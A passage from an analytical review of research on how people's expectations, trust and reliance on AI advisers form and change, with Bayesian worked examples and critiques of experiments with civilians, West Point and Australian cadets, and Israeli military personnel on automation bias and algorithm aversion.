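Kocielnik and colleagues gave people true information instead. They built an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. People in a preliminary test expected such a system to be right about 75 percent of the time, so the researchers made theirs right 50 percent of the time to ensure that it fell short of users' expectations.

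Before using the system, some participants saw a gauge showing its true accuracy. Others saw four example sentences with the system's classification of each, including one it arguably got wrong, or a slider that could reduce false alarms but increase missed requests, or the reverse. These three aids correspond to the three sources of expectation: outside information, understanding and experience.

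In the first study, which had 116 participants after exclusions, people who saw the gauge lowered their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 77 percent to 68 percent, only a third of the way to the figure on the screen. They had already tried the assistant on four emails, and that brief experience may have influenced them more than the gauge did. The examples made people feel they understood the system better, but the researchers did not test whether they could predict its errors.

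In the second study, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Each version was correct on 10 of the emails. The first made eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the second made two false alarms and missed eight requests. After the task, people estimated the first version's accuracy at 71 percent and the second's at 58 percent. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because false alarms take less effort to deal with than missed requests. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but has to find a missed request and schedule the meeting by hand.

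If that is right, operators may judge an adviser by the work its errors cause them. On a warship, the errors that do the most harm to other people may be the ones that cause the operator the least work, such as a wrong "hostile" label, which takes no extra effort to accept.

Preparation increased acceptance of the assistant only in the version with many misses, from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7, or about half a standard deviation. Acceptance meant finding the assistant helpful and being willing to recommend it. The researchers found no effect on how accurately or quickly people did the task in either version. A crew may therefore become more content with a system that is wrong half the time without getting better at catching its errors.

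Newer evidence on warnings supports this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with AI advice. It concludes that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour.

### Intending to rely and relying

Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, tries to connect expectations to reliance in one model. The data come from a questionnaire that 345 university-educated civilians filled in about decision-support systems they already used. Rehman fitted a set of equations to their answers. In simplified form, with every quantity in standard deviations, the last two steps are

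trust = 0.41 × expected performance + 0.32 × perceived reliability + 0.28 × perceived responsiveness + 0.19 × expected ease + error

intention to rely = 0.71 × trust + error

Expected performance is the strongest of the four predictors of trust. All else equal, a person whose expected performance is one standard deviation higher would have trust 0.41 standard deviations higher. Expected performance is also closely tied to how easy people find the system to use (0.64), which is worrying if a smooth display makes an adviser seem more accurate than it is. But respondents answered all the questions at one time, so the influence could also run the other way, and people who trust a system may find it easier to use. Because the respondents were regular users, the survey also provides little evidence about expectations before first use.

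The last variable in the model is *intended reliance*, which *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) defines as a stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions. Observed reliance is what people do when they receive advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both and found a correlation of only 0.425, so intended reliance accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

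If both results held for the same people, and trust affected behaviour only through intention, the correlation between trust and behaviour would be about 0.30 (0.71 × 0.425). Trust would then account for 9 percent of the variation in reliance. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different people and scales, but it shows that trust can predict people's stated intentions much better than their behaviour.

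Low expectations did have one useful effect in the same experiment. People who said they relied less on the AI used the underlying evidence more. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Twelve military experts on a machine teammate

There is little direct evidence on what military people expect. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 12 people with military backgrounds and experience of command and control. All 12 worked for Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey, which wanted their help in designing a simulated environment for research on human-AI teams.

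Few of the operators had used anything like a machine teammate. Five said they used no autonomous systems. Another five named such things as car safety features, recommendation software, computer games and basic shipboard automation, and had to extrapolate from those.

When asked what would make them trust an autonomous teammate, three respondents mentioned understanding how it reaches its decisions, two mentioned a good record, and two mentioned the ability to signal when a problem lies outside its limits. Erratic or surprising actions would damage their trust. When rating a list of features, respondents agreed most strongly that the machine should report progress and changes (4.67 out of 5) and accept guidance from teammates (4.50). Respecting the chain of command and warning people about conditions in which it was likely to fail both scored 4.25. Some of their doubts concerned authority.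 One respondent insisted that a human be involved in decisions about weapons, and another thought the law would never let a machine replace the human in fire control. The most common response to the idea of making human and machine roles interchangeable was disagreement.

These answers mainly describe what the respondents demand of an adviser, which may differ from what they predict it will do. An officer can insist that an adviser flag its own limits while predicting that it won't. Still, the wish for such warnings suggests that the respondents did not see advisers as either flawless or broken, since warnings would be useless in both cases. Their dislike of surprises is harder to satisfy, because an adviser can correct an officer only by disagreeing, and a correct disagreement may well come as a surprise.

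McCarthy and colleagues describe "significant skepticism" among their 12 participants, whereas the civilians in the placebo studies were optimistic. A sample of 12 colleagues from one firm in 2023 cannot establish how officers think now, but their skepticism is a reason not to assume that officers start with the same expectations as civilians. Rank and experience may matter too, since cadets in Lushenko's survey trusted military AI more than war college officers did.

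The civilian results would carry over to command only if officers also had no better information about the adviser than a description. That is plausible in the first days with a new adviser, but less so for an analyst who has worked with it for months and learned which of its labels were wrong. Officers' expectations would also have to affect their decisions, which may not happen where procedure dictates when to follow the software. A commander who sees only the staff's briefing may have no opinion of the software and be acting on expectations about the staff officer who vouches for the plan. Researchers could test the central point by giving officers the same adviser with different test reports and recording their answers before and after each piece of advice.

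## How experience and errors change expectations

Once operators start using an adviser, they can see for themselves how often it is right. A single error may barely change their opinion of the adviser or may ruin that opinion, depending on what they thought possible beforehand.

### The arithmetic of one error

Suppose an officer on the warship thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the adviser is sound and right 99.9 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance that it is faulty and right only 60 percent of the time. This is close to the perfect-automation schema, although the officer allows even a sound machine one error in a thousand. The officer expects the next label to be right with probability

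0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.979

The adviser then labels an airliner as a fighter, and the officer learns of the mistake. A sound adviser had a 0.1 percent chance of making it, and a faulty one a 40 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is sound is now

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.045

Expected accuracy drops from 98 percent to 62 percent (0.045 × 0.999 + 0.955 × 0.60).

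A second officer expects ordinary errors, and a Beta(8, 2) distribution can represent this belief. It spreads probability over all possible accuracies and carries about as much weight as ten past cases, eight right and two wrong. Its mean is 8/10, or 80 percent. After one more error, the distribution becomes Beta(8, 3), with a mean of 8/11, or about 73 percent.

The second officer also began with a lower expectation than the first, so the table includes a third officer, who starts at 98 percent like the first but considers any accuracy possible, like the second.

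| Officer's initial belief | Expected accuracy at first | After one error | After one error and 12 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect or faulty | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 80% | 73% | 87% |
| Beta(9.8, 0.2) | 98% | 89% | 95% |

The first officer's trust is fragile because the officer considers no level of accuracy between 60 and 99.9 percent. An adviser that is right 90 percent of the time will eventually make an error, and this officer will take it as strong evidence of a fault. In theory, twelve correct labels would restore the lost trust, but the officer may stop consulting the adviser after the error and never see them.

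In this example, Bayes' rule gives the same final estimate whether the error comes before or after the twelve correct labels. But order does seem to affect people's trust and reliance. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a dissertation, found that people trusted an aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people relied more on an AI if the first suggestion they saw was correct.

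The example also treats all errors alike, whether the task is easy or hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a test with 577 people, in which an AI made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of easier or harder diagram tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though an easy error might be expected to reduce trust more by casting doubt on the machine's basic competence.

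People may not follow Bayes' rule closely. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 US residents looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. Under Bayes' rule, even in a version that allows for common biases, people who are almost certain should change their estimates little. These participants changed theirs most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. Simpler rules, such as moving a fixed part of the way towards a belief that fits the AI's opinion, predicted their answers better. Although the experiment measured beliefs about the faces rather than about the AI's reliability, it is a reason to treat the officers' figures as what their beliefs imply, not as a forecast of what officers would do.

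### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) observed a similar loss of trust in a military task, though their participants were students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. In the three studies of *The role of trust in automation reliance*, the students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether a camouflaged soldier was present.

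The students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when its performance did not justify this.

The updating example suggests why an explanation can have both effects. An explanation makes people consider a third possibility, that the aid works but makes mistakes under some conditions. Suppose the first officer had given this possibility a 20 percent chance, with an accuracy of 90 percent, and had lowered the chance of a nearly perfect adviser to 75 percent. One error would then have reduced the adviser's expected accuracy to 75 percent instead of 62. A false explanation can have the same effect, so explanations can keep people relying on a bad aid as well as a good one.

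An explanation improves appropriate reliance only if it helps operators tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, students who learn that a tree's shadow can look like a person can check the image again when the aid reports a soldier near trees. If they conclude only that the errors are understandable, they will accept more of the aid's answers, both right and wrong.

Knowing how a system works can even make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote job application letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant did, and others a description of how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The study was small and its participants were civilians, but armed forces should not assume that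 a lecture on how language models work will make staff officers better at catching a model's mistakes.

### Learning where an adviser fails

To catch errors efficiently, operators need a mental model that includes when the adviser fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. To study how people learn this boundary, they paid online workers to play a game, with 25 workers in each condition.

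Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only when Marvin had more than an 80 percent chance of being right. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust its answers.

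In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override it on those too, but later made a mistake on another red one. She apparently realised only then that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Workers scored lower when they had to learn two rules, such as "red squares or small circles", instead of one. They also generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. They still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 percent of the objects covered by a rule and never on others. But they barely improved when it failed on 85 percent of those objects and 15 percent of the rest, and only about half of them chose the best action.

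Pay may explain part of that last result. When the rule did not apply, Marvin was right 85 percent of the time, so accepting its answer earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when all its errors fell under the rule. Workers therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

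An adviser's errors can look random to an operator even when they have a simple cause. For example, a vision model might fail on pictures from one type of camera, but the analyst's display might not show which camera took them. Bansal and colleagues point out that people and machines often have different information about a case. A draft plan also has far more features than a coloured shape, so a staff may struggle to work out which one caused the error.

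### When an update moves the errors

A software update can suddenly make an operator's mental model of an AI wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), which reports related work by the same group, describes an experiment in which people played 150 rounds with an AI whose accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent halfway through. Team performance improved if the new version was still right wherever the old one had been, but fell if the update introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the AI, even though the AI was more accurate overall.

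Marvin's payoffs show how this can happen. Out of 100 objects, the old version judges 80 correctly, and an experienced worker accepts exactly those answers and earns 320 cents. The new version judges 85 correctly, but these include only 70 of the original 80. A worker with unchanged habits therefore accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and earns 120 cents (70 × 4 − 10 × 16). If the update had kept all 80 and added five, the worker would still have earned 320 cents with the same habits, and could have learned to earn 340.

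Teams recover as people learn the new pattern, but make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that recovery will take longer if users don't understand how the model's reasoning has changed, a problem it calls "update opacity". Users may also assume that the latest version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which simply telling people about an update helped repair trust after failures. Such a notice gives a military operator reason to start checking the kinds of answer that had seemed safe.

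Maven's users would face this problem if another language model replaced Claude. Future advisers may change continually. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, propose planning software for the US Army that would keep adapting to new data and staff feedback, and retain expertise when personnel rotate. New staff could then avoid starting from scratch. But they would inherit an adviser shaped by their predecessors without knowing, as those predecessors did, where it tends to fail, and they might never have time to find out if it kept changing.

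### Two advisers and a lost battle

Marvin's workers learned after each choice whether it had worked, but a commander often makes several decisions, with advice from several sources, before seeing any result. Parakh and Feigh studied this situation with 26 video-game players, who played the commander in six short naval battles.

Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, an adviser called DefenseAI suggested how many should defend, and another called OffenseAI suggested how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. The final score was the damage to the enemy carrier minus the damage to the player's own, and a negative score appeared as zero.

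Both advisers gave flawed advice. DefenseAI favoured launching several aircraft together as soon as the enemy arrived, but players tended to score higher when they launched them later and a few at a time. OffenseAI favoured early attacks, but the timing of attacks affected the score less. Players who lost after following both advisers would therefore have gained most by changing their defence.

Players often kept the same defence after a bad game and attacked later in the next one. They were much less likely to delay their attacks after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser for their losses. Players also became more cautious overall after heavy losses (scores of −4 or below) than after wins of the same size (*p* = 0.043). When Parakh and Feigh included games won or lost by a single point, the difference was no longer significant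 (*p* = 0.135).

The evidence about blame is weak. The published estimates and standard errors imply that the main analysis of attack timing used only 27 transitions from one game to the next, and only two followed a bad game in which the player had attacked late. Players also may not have blamed OffenseAI. Attack and defence drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who thought the defence was too weak had good reason to hold back the attackers. Parakh and Feigh suggest something similar. After each game they asked players whether either adviser had made mistakes, but they did not analyse the answers for this paper.

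If one program summarised the intelligence, another ranked the targets and a third drafted the plan, a commander could not tell from a defeat alone which one had failed. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier research in which people tended to credit both the human and the AI for good outcomes but to blame only one of them for bad outcomes. A commander who does the same may discard a good adviser and keep the one that caused the defeat.

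### Long runs without an error

An adviser that almost never fails can make operators complacent. An operator who thinks in all-or-nothing terms sees almost no reason to check the next label after even a short run of correct ones.

Less checking also makes the adviser's record look better than it is. If an adviser gets 3 percent of its labels wrong and an analyst checks one label in twenty, the adviser makes 30 errors in a thousand labels and the analyst finds one or two. An analyst who forgets how few labels they checked may conclude that the adviser is wrong about 0.15 percent of the time, and check even fewer.

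An analyst who doesn't check every label isn't necessarily lazy. If an adviser is wrong once in a thousand labels and each check takes 30 seconds, checking everything takes more than eight hours for each error found. That is a poor use of time if the error is a misplaced truck, but worthwhile if it is a hospital on a target list.

An adviser with a long error-free record can still have a substantial error rate. An adviser that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 labels right in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). In general, after *n* cases without an error, an error rate as high as roughly 3/*n* is still plausible.

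Learning what causes rare failures takes longer still. Suppose one vehicle in fifty is partly covered by snow, and the adviser misidentifies half of these and no others, so that it makes one error per hundred labels. An analyst who checks every label will see about three errors in 300 labels, which might be enough to suspect the snow. If the analyst checks only one label in twenty, seeing three errors will take about 6,000 labels, and conditions may have changed by then.

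Past success also shows only how well an adviser works under the conditions in which it was used. A thousand correct labels are little evidence of how it will perform once the enemy learns which features it detects and disguises vehicles accordingly. Exercises that include deliberate failures can give operators experience that would take years to gain in normal use.

Little direct evidence shows how these habits develop over months of work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that researchers had largely neglected how such teams develop over the long term. Their review covered research on human-computer interaction, so it may have missed military work published elsewhere.

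### When the truth arrives late or never

Operators can learn from an error only if someone discovers it. An analyst who accepts a wrong label may discover the mistake the next day, when a drone passes over again. But a commander may never find out whether a rejected plan was better than the one the staff carried out.

A unit can misjudge both its adviser and its own analysts if it investigates only the targets it strikes. Suppose an adviser proposes 100 targets, 80 of them correct. Analysts accept 60, of which 54 are correct, and reject the other 40, although 26 of those are also correct. If the unit later investigates only the 60 targets it struck, it will find that the adviser was right 90 percent of the time. It will overestimate the adviser and won't learn that most of its own rejections were mistakes.

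Even when a plan's result is known, it is ambiguous, because good plans can fail and bad ones can succeed. Suppose a good adviser's plans win 70 percent of battles and a poor adviser's win 50 percent. A commander who at first considers the two equally likely, and then wins a battle with the adviser's plan, should put the chance that the adviser is good at 58 percent (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). Reaching 95 percent would typically take about 36 similar battles, more than any commander is likely to fight with the same adviser under the same conditions.

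Commanders can learn faster from the smaller predictions in a plan. A plan may assume that an enemy column will reach a bridge by six o'clock, or that a battalion will burn a third of its fuel on the first day. If the staff records these predictions, it can check them within hours, regardless of who wins the battle. These checks test how accurately the adviser assessed the situation, but not whether it chose the best plan. The unit could also investigate a random sample of the proposals it rejected, to correct the distortion in its target record.

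Units can also pool their experience of rare failures. If an adviser makes a certain kind of error once in 10,000 labels, a unit that reviews 100 labels a day will see it about once every 100 days and may dismiss it as a one-off. Fifty such units would together see it about every two days, and could recognise the pattern within a week or two if they reported their errors to one office. The office would also need to know which version of the adviser produced each label, or it might warn units about a fault that the last update had already fixed.

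## Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments with military personnel

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) challenges the common fear that soldiers will defer to military AI and approve almost anything it recommends. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume this without evidence and tend to overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, helped run one of the few experiments that test the assumption on military personnel.

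To test for over-reliance and under-reliance properly, researchers must know which advice was wrong and compare the machine with a human source. Most of the experiments do one of these better than the other, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. None were soldiers, but researchers later repeated the experiment at West Point. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

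Participants practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. After they gave their first answer, a supposed teammate usually offered an opinion, and they could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

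They also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on familiarity with the subject, experience such as programming, and answers to two quiz questions. They expected people with no background to avoid AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and well-informed people to rely on it about the right amount. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The table gives the model's predictions of how often people changed their answer after AI advice.

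| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the expected shape, but the fall at the upper end is less certain than the table suggests. With *b* as the combined score and *p* as the probability of changing an answer, the fitted equation is, leaving other factors aside,

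ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The equation peaks at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the equation links more background with more switching. The published 16 percent matches the equation's value at a score of 1, but the highest score was 0.86, where the equation gives about 19 percent. The raw averages also fall after peaking near the average participant's score, so the decline isn't purely a product of the equation.

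More seriously, the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than automation bias. Participants identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice aircraft correctly, or 53 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. Someone with 53 percent accuracy who accepted every correction and rejected all bad advice would change 23.5 percent of answers (0.5 × 0.47). Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would change 25 percent. The actual average of 23 percent is close to both, so it does not show whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

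An appendix to the paper has better evidence. Among people who did poorly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the lowest levels of AI background were improvements, so advice did them about as much harm as good. Nearly 70 percent of the changes made by those with the highest levels were improvements. This supports the idea that people who know more about AI use it better, at least when they are weak at the task itself. But people who had studied AI probably also differed from the others in education and ability.

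These civilians were also selective about deferring to machines. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the source was well tested, but more often for the AI when the source was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer a partly trained algorithm to a partly trained person. Participants with a perfect practice score changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong. This makes sense because weaker participants had more errors to correct.

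In Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, civilians reversed 58 to 67 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn's overall switching rate is lower, but it also includes cases in which the advice confirmed the participant's answer. If participants hardly ever changed a confirmed answer, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

### The same task at West Point

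West Point cadets were much better at this task than members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on it. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director had emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

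The researchers tested for automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was hidden.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
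| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of rates for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The lower rates divide by all easy rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right. The higher rates come from a regression that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI, and knowledge of AI. They are the better guide to what would happen if an adviser made a mistake. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

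Cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the source was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. Whether the source was a human (6.1 percent) or an AI (6.5 percent) made no significant difference. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate for cadets (14 percent), so these percentages are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often cadets change their minds.

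Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets had learned to base their confidence on evidence. That habit is good when testing predicts accuracy, but in this experiment well-tested sources, like the others, were right only at random. The result therefore shows that cadets acted on a description of the source, but not that they could tell good advice from bad.

### Agreement counted as rejection

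The aversion rates seem to include people who already agreed with the AI, so two conclusions that Kahn and colleagues drew from them are unreliable. The first, based on the similarity of the two groups' rates, is that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The second is that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

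The paper describes a filter that keeps only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. However, the results include 516 rounds, almost exactly the number expected without the filter. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, which gives about 519 rounds. With random advice, the filter would have left only about half as many.

About 258 of those 516 rounds had correct advice. If all 229 cases of "aversion" were real refusals of that advice, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 229 of the 258 rounds, or 89 percent. That is not credible for people who got 77 percent right in practice. The civilians' first answers would have to be wrong 90 percent of the time. It is much more likely that the researchers coded everyone who received correct advice and didn't change their answer as averse, including those who were right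 from the start.

By that rule, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would count as averse in 50 percent of rounds. That is about the highest possible rate, because only half of the advice was right. Two groups that seldom change their answers will both score somewhat below 50 percent, even if they treat good advice very differently.

This could hide many refused corrections. If first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, a rough estimate is that right advice would have confirmed about 199 of the cadets' answers and contradicted 59. Cadets changed about 29 answers after right advice (258 − 229), so they would have refused about 30 of the 59 corrections, or half. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 304 refusals of 382 corrections, or 80 percent.

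On these figures, cadets would be much less averse than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues originally predicted. But the correction is unreliable, because the number of rounds with right advice could easily be twenty above or below half, which is most of the 29 changes, and time pressure may have made first answers less accurate. The reported rates are poor evidence about aversion in either direction.

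Even with correct coding, a refusal would not establish aversion to machines. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. Comparing refusals of the same correct advice from the AI and from the human analyst would help distinguish these explanations, and the experiment contains the data needed for this comparison.

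### Training, skill and three years

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents it as an effect of training, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. They did not compare cadets who had received AI training with similar cadets who had not, and West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random. Cadets may also have taken more care with a military task than members of the public answering an online survey.

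Skill is a plausible alternative explanation for the gap. A cadet who recognises a friendly aircraft needs less advice and will more often notice when the advice is wrong. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores were a crude measure of skill because they covered only five aircraft. Someone whose true accuracy is 77 percent would get three or fewer right about a third of the time.

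The cadets were also less willing than the civilians to take advice from a human. Civilians changed 11.1 percent of their answers after advice from a human analyst and 12.1 percent after advice from an AI, while cadets changed about half as many in both cases. This makes a general explanation, such as skill, more likely than training about AI in particular.

Knowledge of AI does not clearly explain the difference either. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the background score and the matched civilians 0.25. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that cadets were further along the earlier curve, towards appropriate reliance. But according to the fitted equation, people change their answers most at a score of almost exactly 0.41. The comparison is rough, because the raw averages put this peak lower and the researchers weighted the score differently in the two studies. AI background also had no significant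 effect in the regression on wrong advice.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out after the civilians had taken part. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but opinions of AI may have changed between the surveys. When asked whether AI is more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. Seeing chatbots make mistakes during those years could have produced some of that scepticism in students at any university, but it would not explain why cadets were also less willing to follow a human analyst.

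The experiment also doesn't measure errors of omission, because participants couldn't revise their answer when no advice arrived. The participants were students of about 22, not experienced commanders. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Labels that made no difference

Australian researchers studied advice that appears while a person is still looking at the scene. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each cadet played a gunner who used a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission.

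Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In some, a person in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or woman walked past with a phone or a gun. The cadets could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips showed boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and classifies objects. The labels were incorrect in some of these clips.

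Neither kind of label had a detectable effect on whether the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to disregard the labels. This outcome differs from both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and they point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both tend to overlook it.

Ignoring the labels may have been reasonable. The briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a correctly labelled rifle didn't show that its owner was hostile. The cadets had to judge that from the person's behaviour, such as whether he aimed at the soldiers. An adviser that identifies objects may have little influence on a decision that depends on intent. It might have more influence if the picture were poor or the object too far away to recognise. With only 81 participants, the experiment may also have been too small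 to detect a modest effect.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest experimental study with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system for two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number of participants at West Point.

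In the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, military personnel assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, supplied by either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limits and because they were unsure who would answer for its mistakes.

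Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). When participants received more detailed information, the difference between the human and AI groups disappeared. According to the abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

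The experiment is good evidence against one fear about deference, that soldiers approve a strike more readily because a machine proposed it. It is much weaker evidence that soldiers catch a machine's errors, because it compares approval rates for two sources, not for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose personnel approved 80 percent of strikes proposed by analysts and 70 percent of those proposed by an AI, and half of the proposals in each group were wrong. The lower rate would look like algorithm aversion, but personnel would still have approved at least 40 percent of the AI's wrong proposals. The finding is therefore compatible with reports that operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds.

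### Aversion or caution

The Israeli experiment varied the source of the proposals, so it can show that personnel treated the AI's proposals differently, but not that they rejected correct proposals, which they must have done for this to count as algorithm aversion. A preference for human intelligence could be a prejudice or a sound judgement about which source is more reliable.

A calculation like the one for the warship shows why the difference might be greatest when many civilians are at risk. Let *q* be the probability that the target is genuine, *B* the value of destroying a genuine target, and *H* the expected harm to civilians, which occurs whether or not the target is genuine. Leaving the law aside, a strike is worthwhile only if

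*qB* > *H*, that is, if *q* > *H* / *B*

Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right about 90 percent of targets and the AI about 80 percent. If the expected harm is 30 percent of the value of destroying a genuine target, the officer should approve a strike recommended by either. If the harm is 85 percent of that value, the officer should approve it only if the analysts recommend it. The officer's opinion of the AI is the same in both cases but changes the decision only in the second. A small, constant doubt about the AI's accuracy could therefore have produced the same pattern without participants becoming more hostile to machines as the stakes rose.

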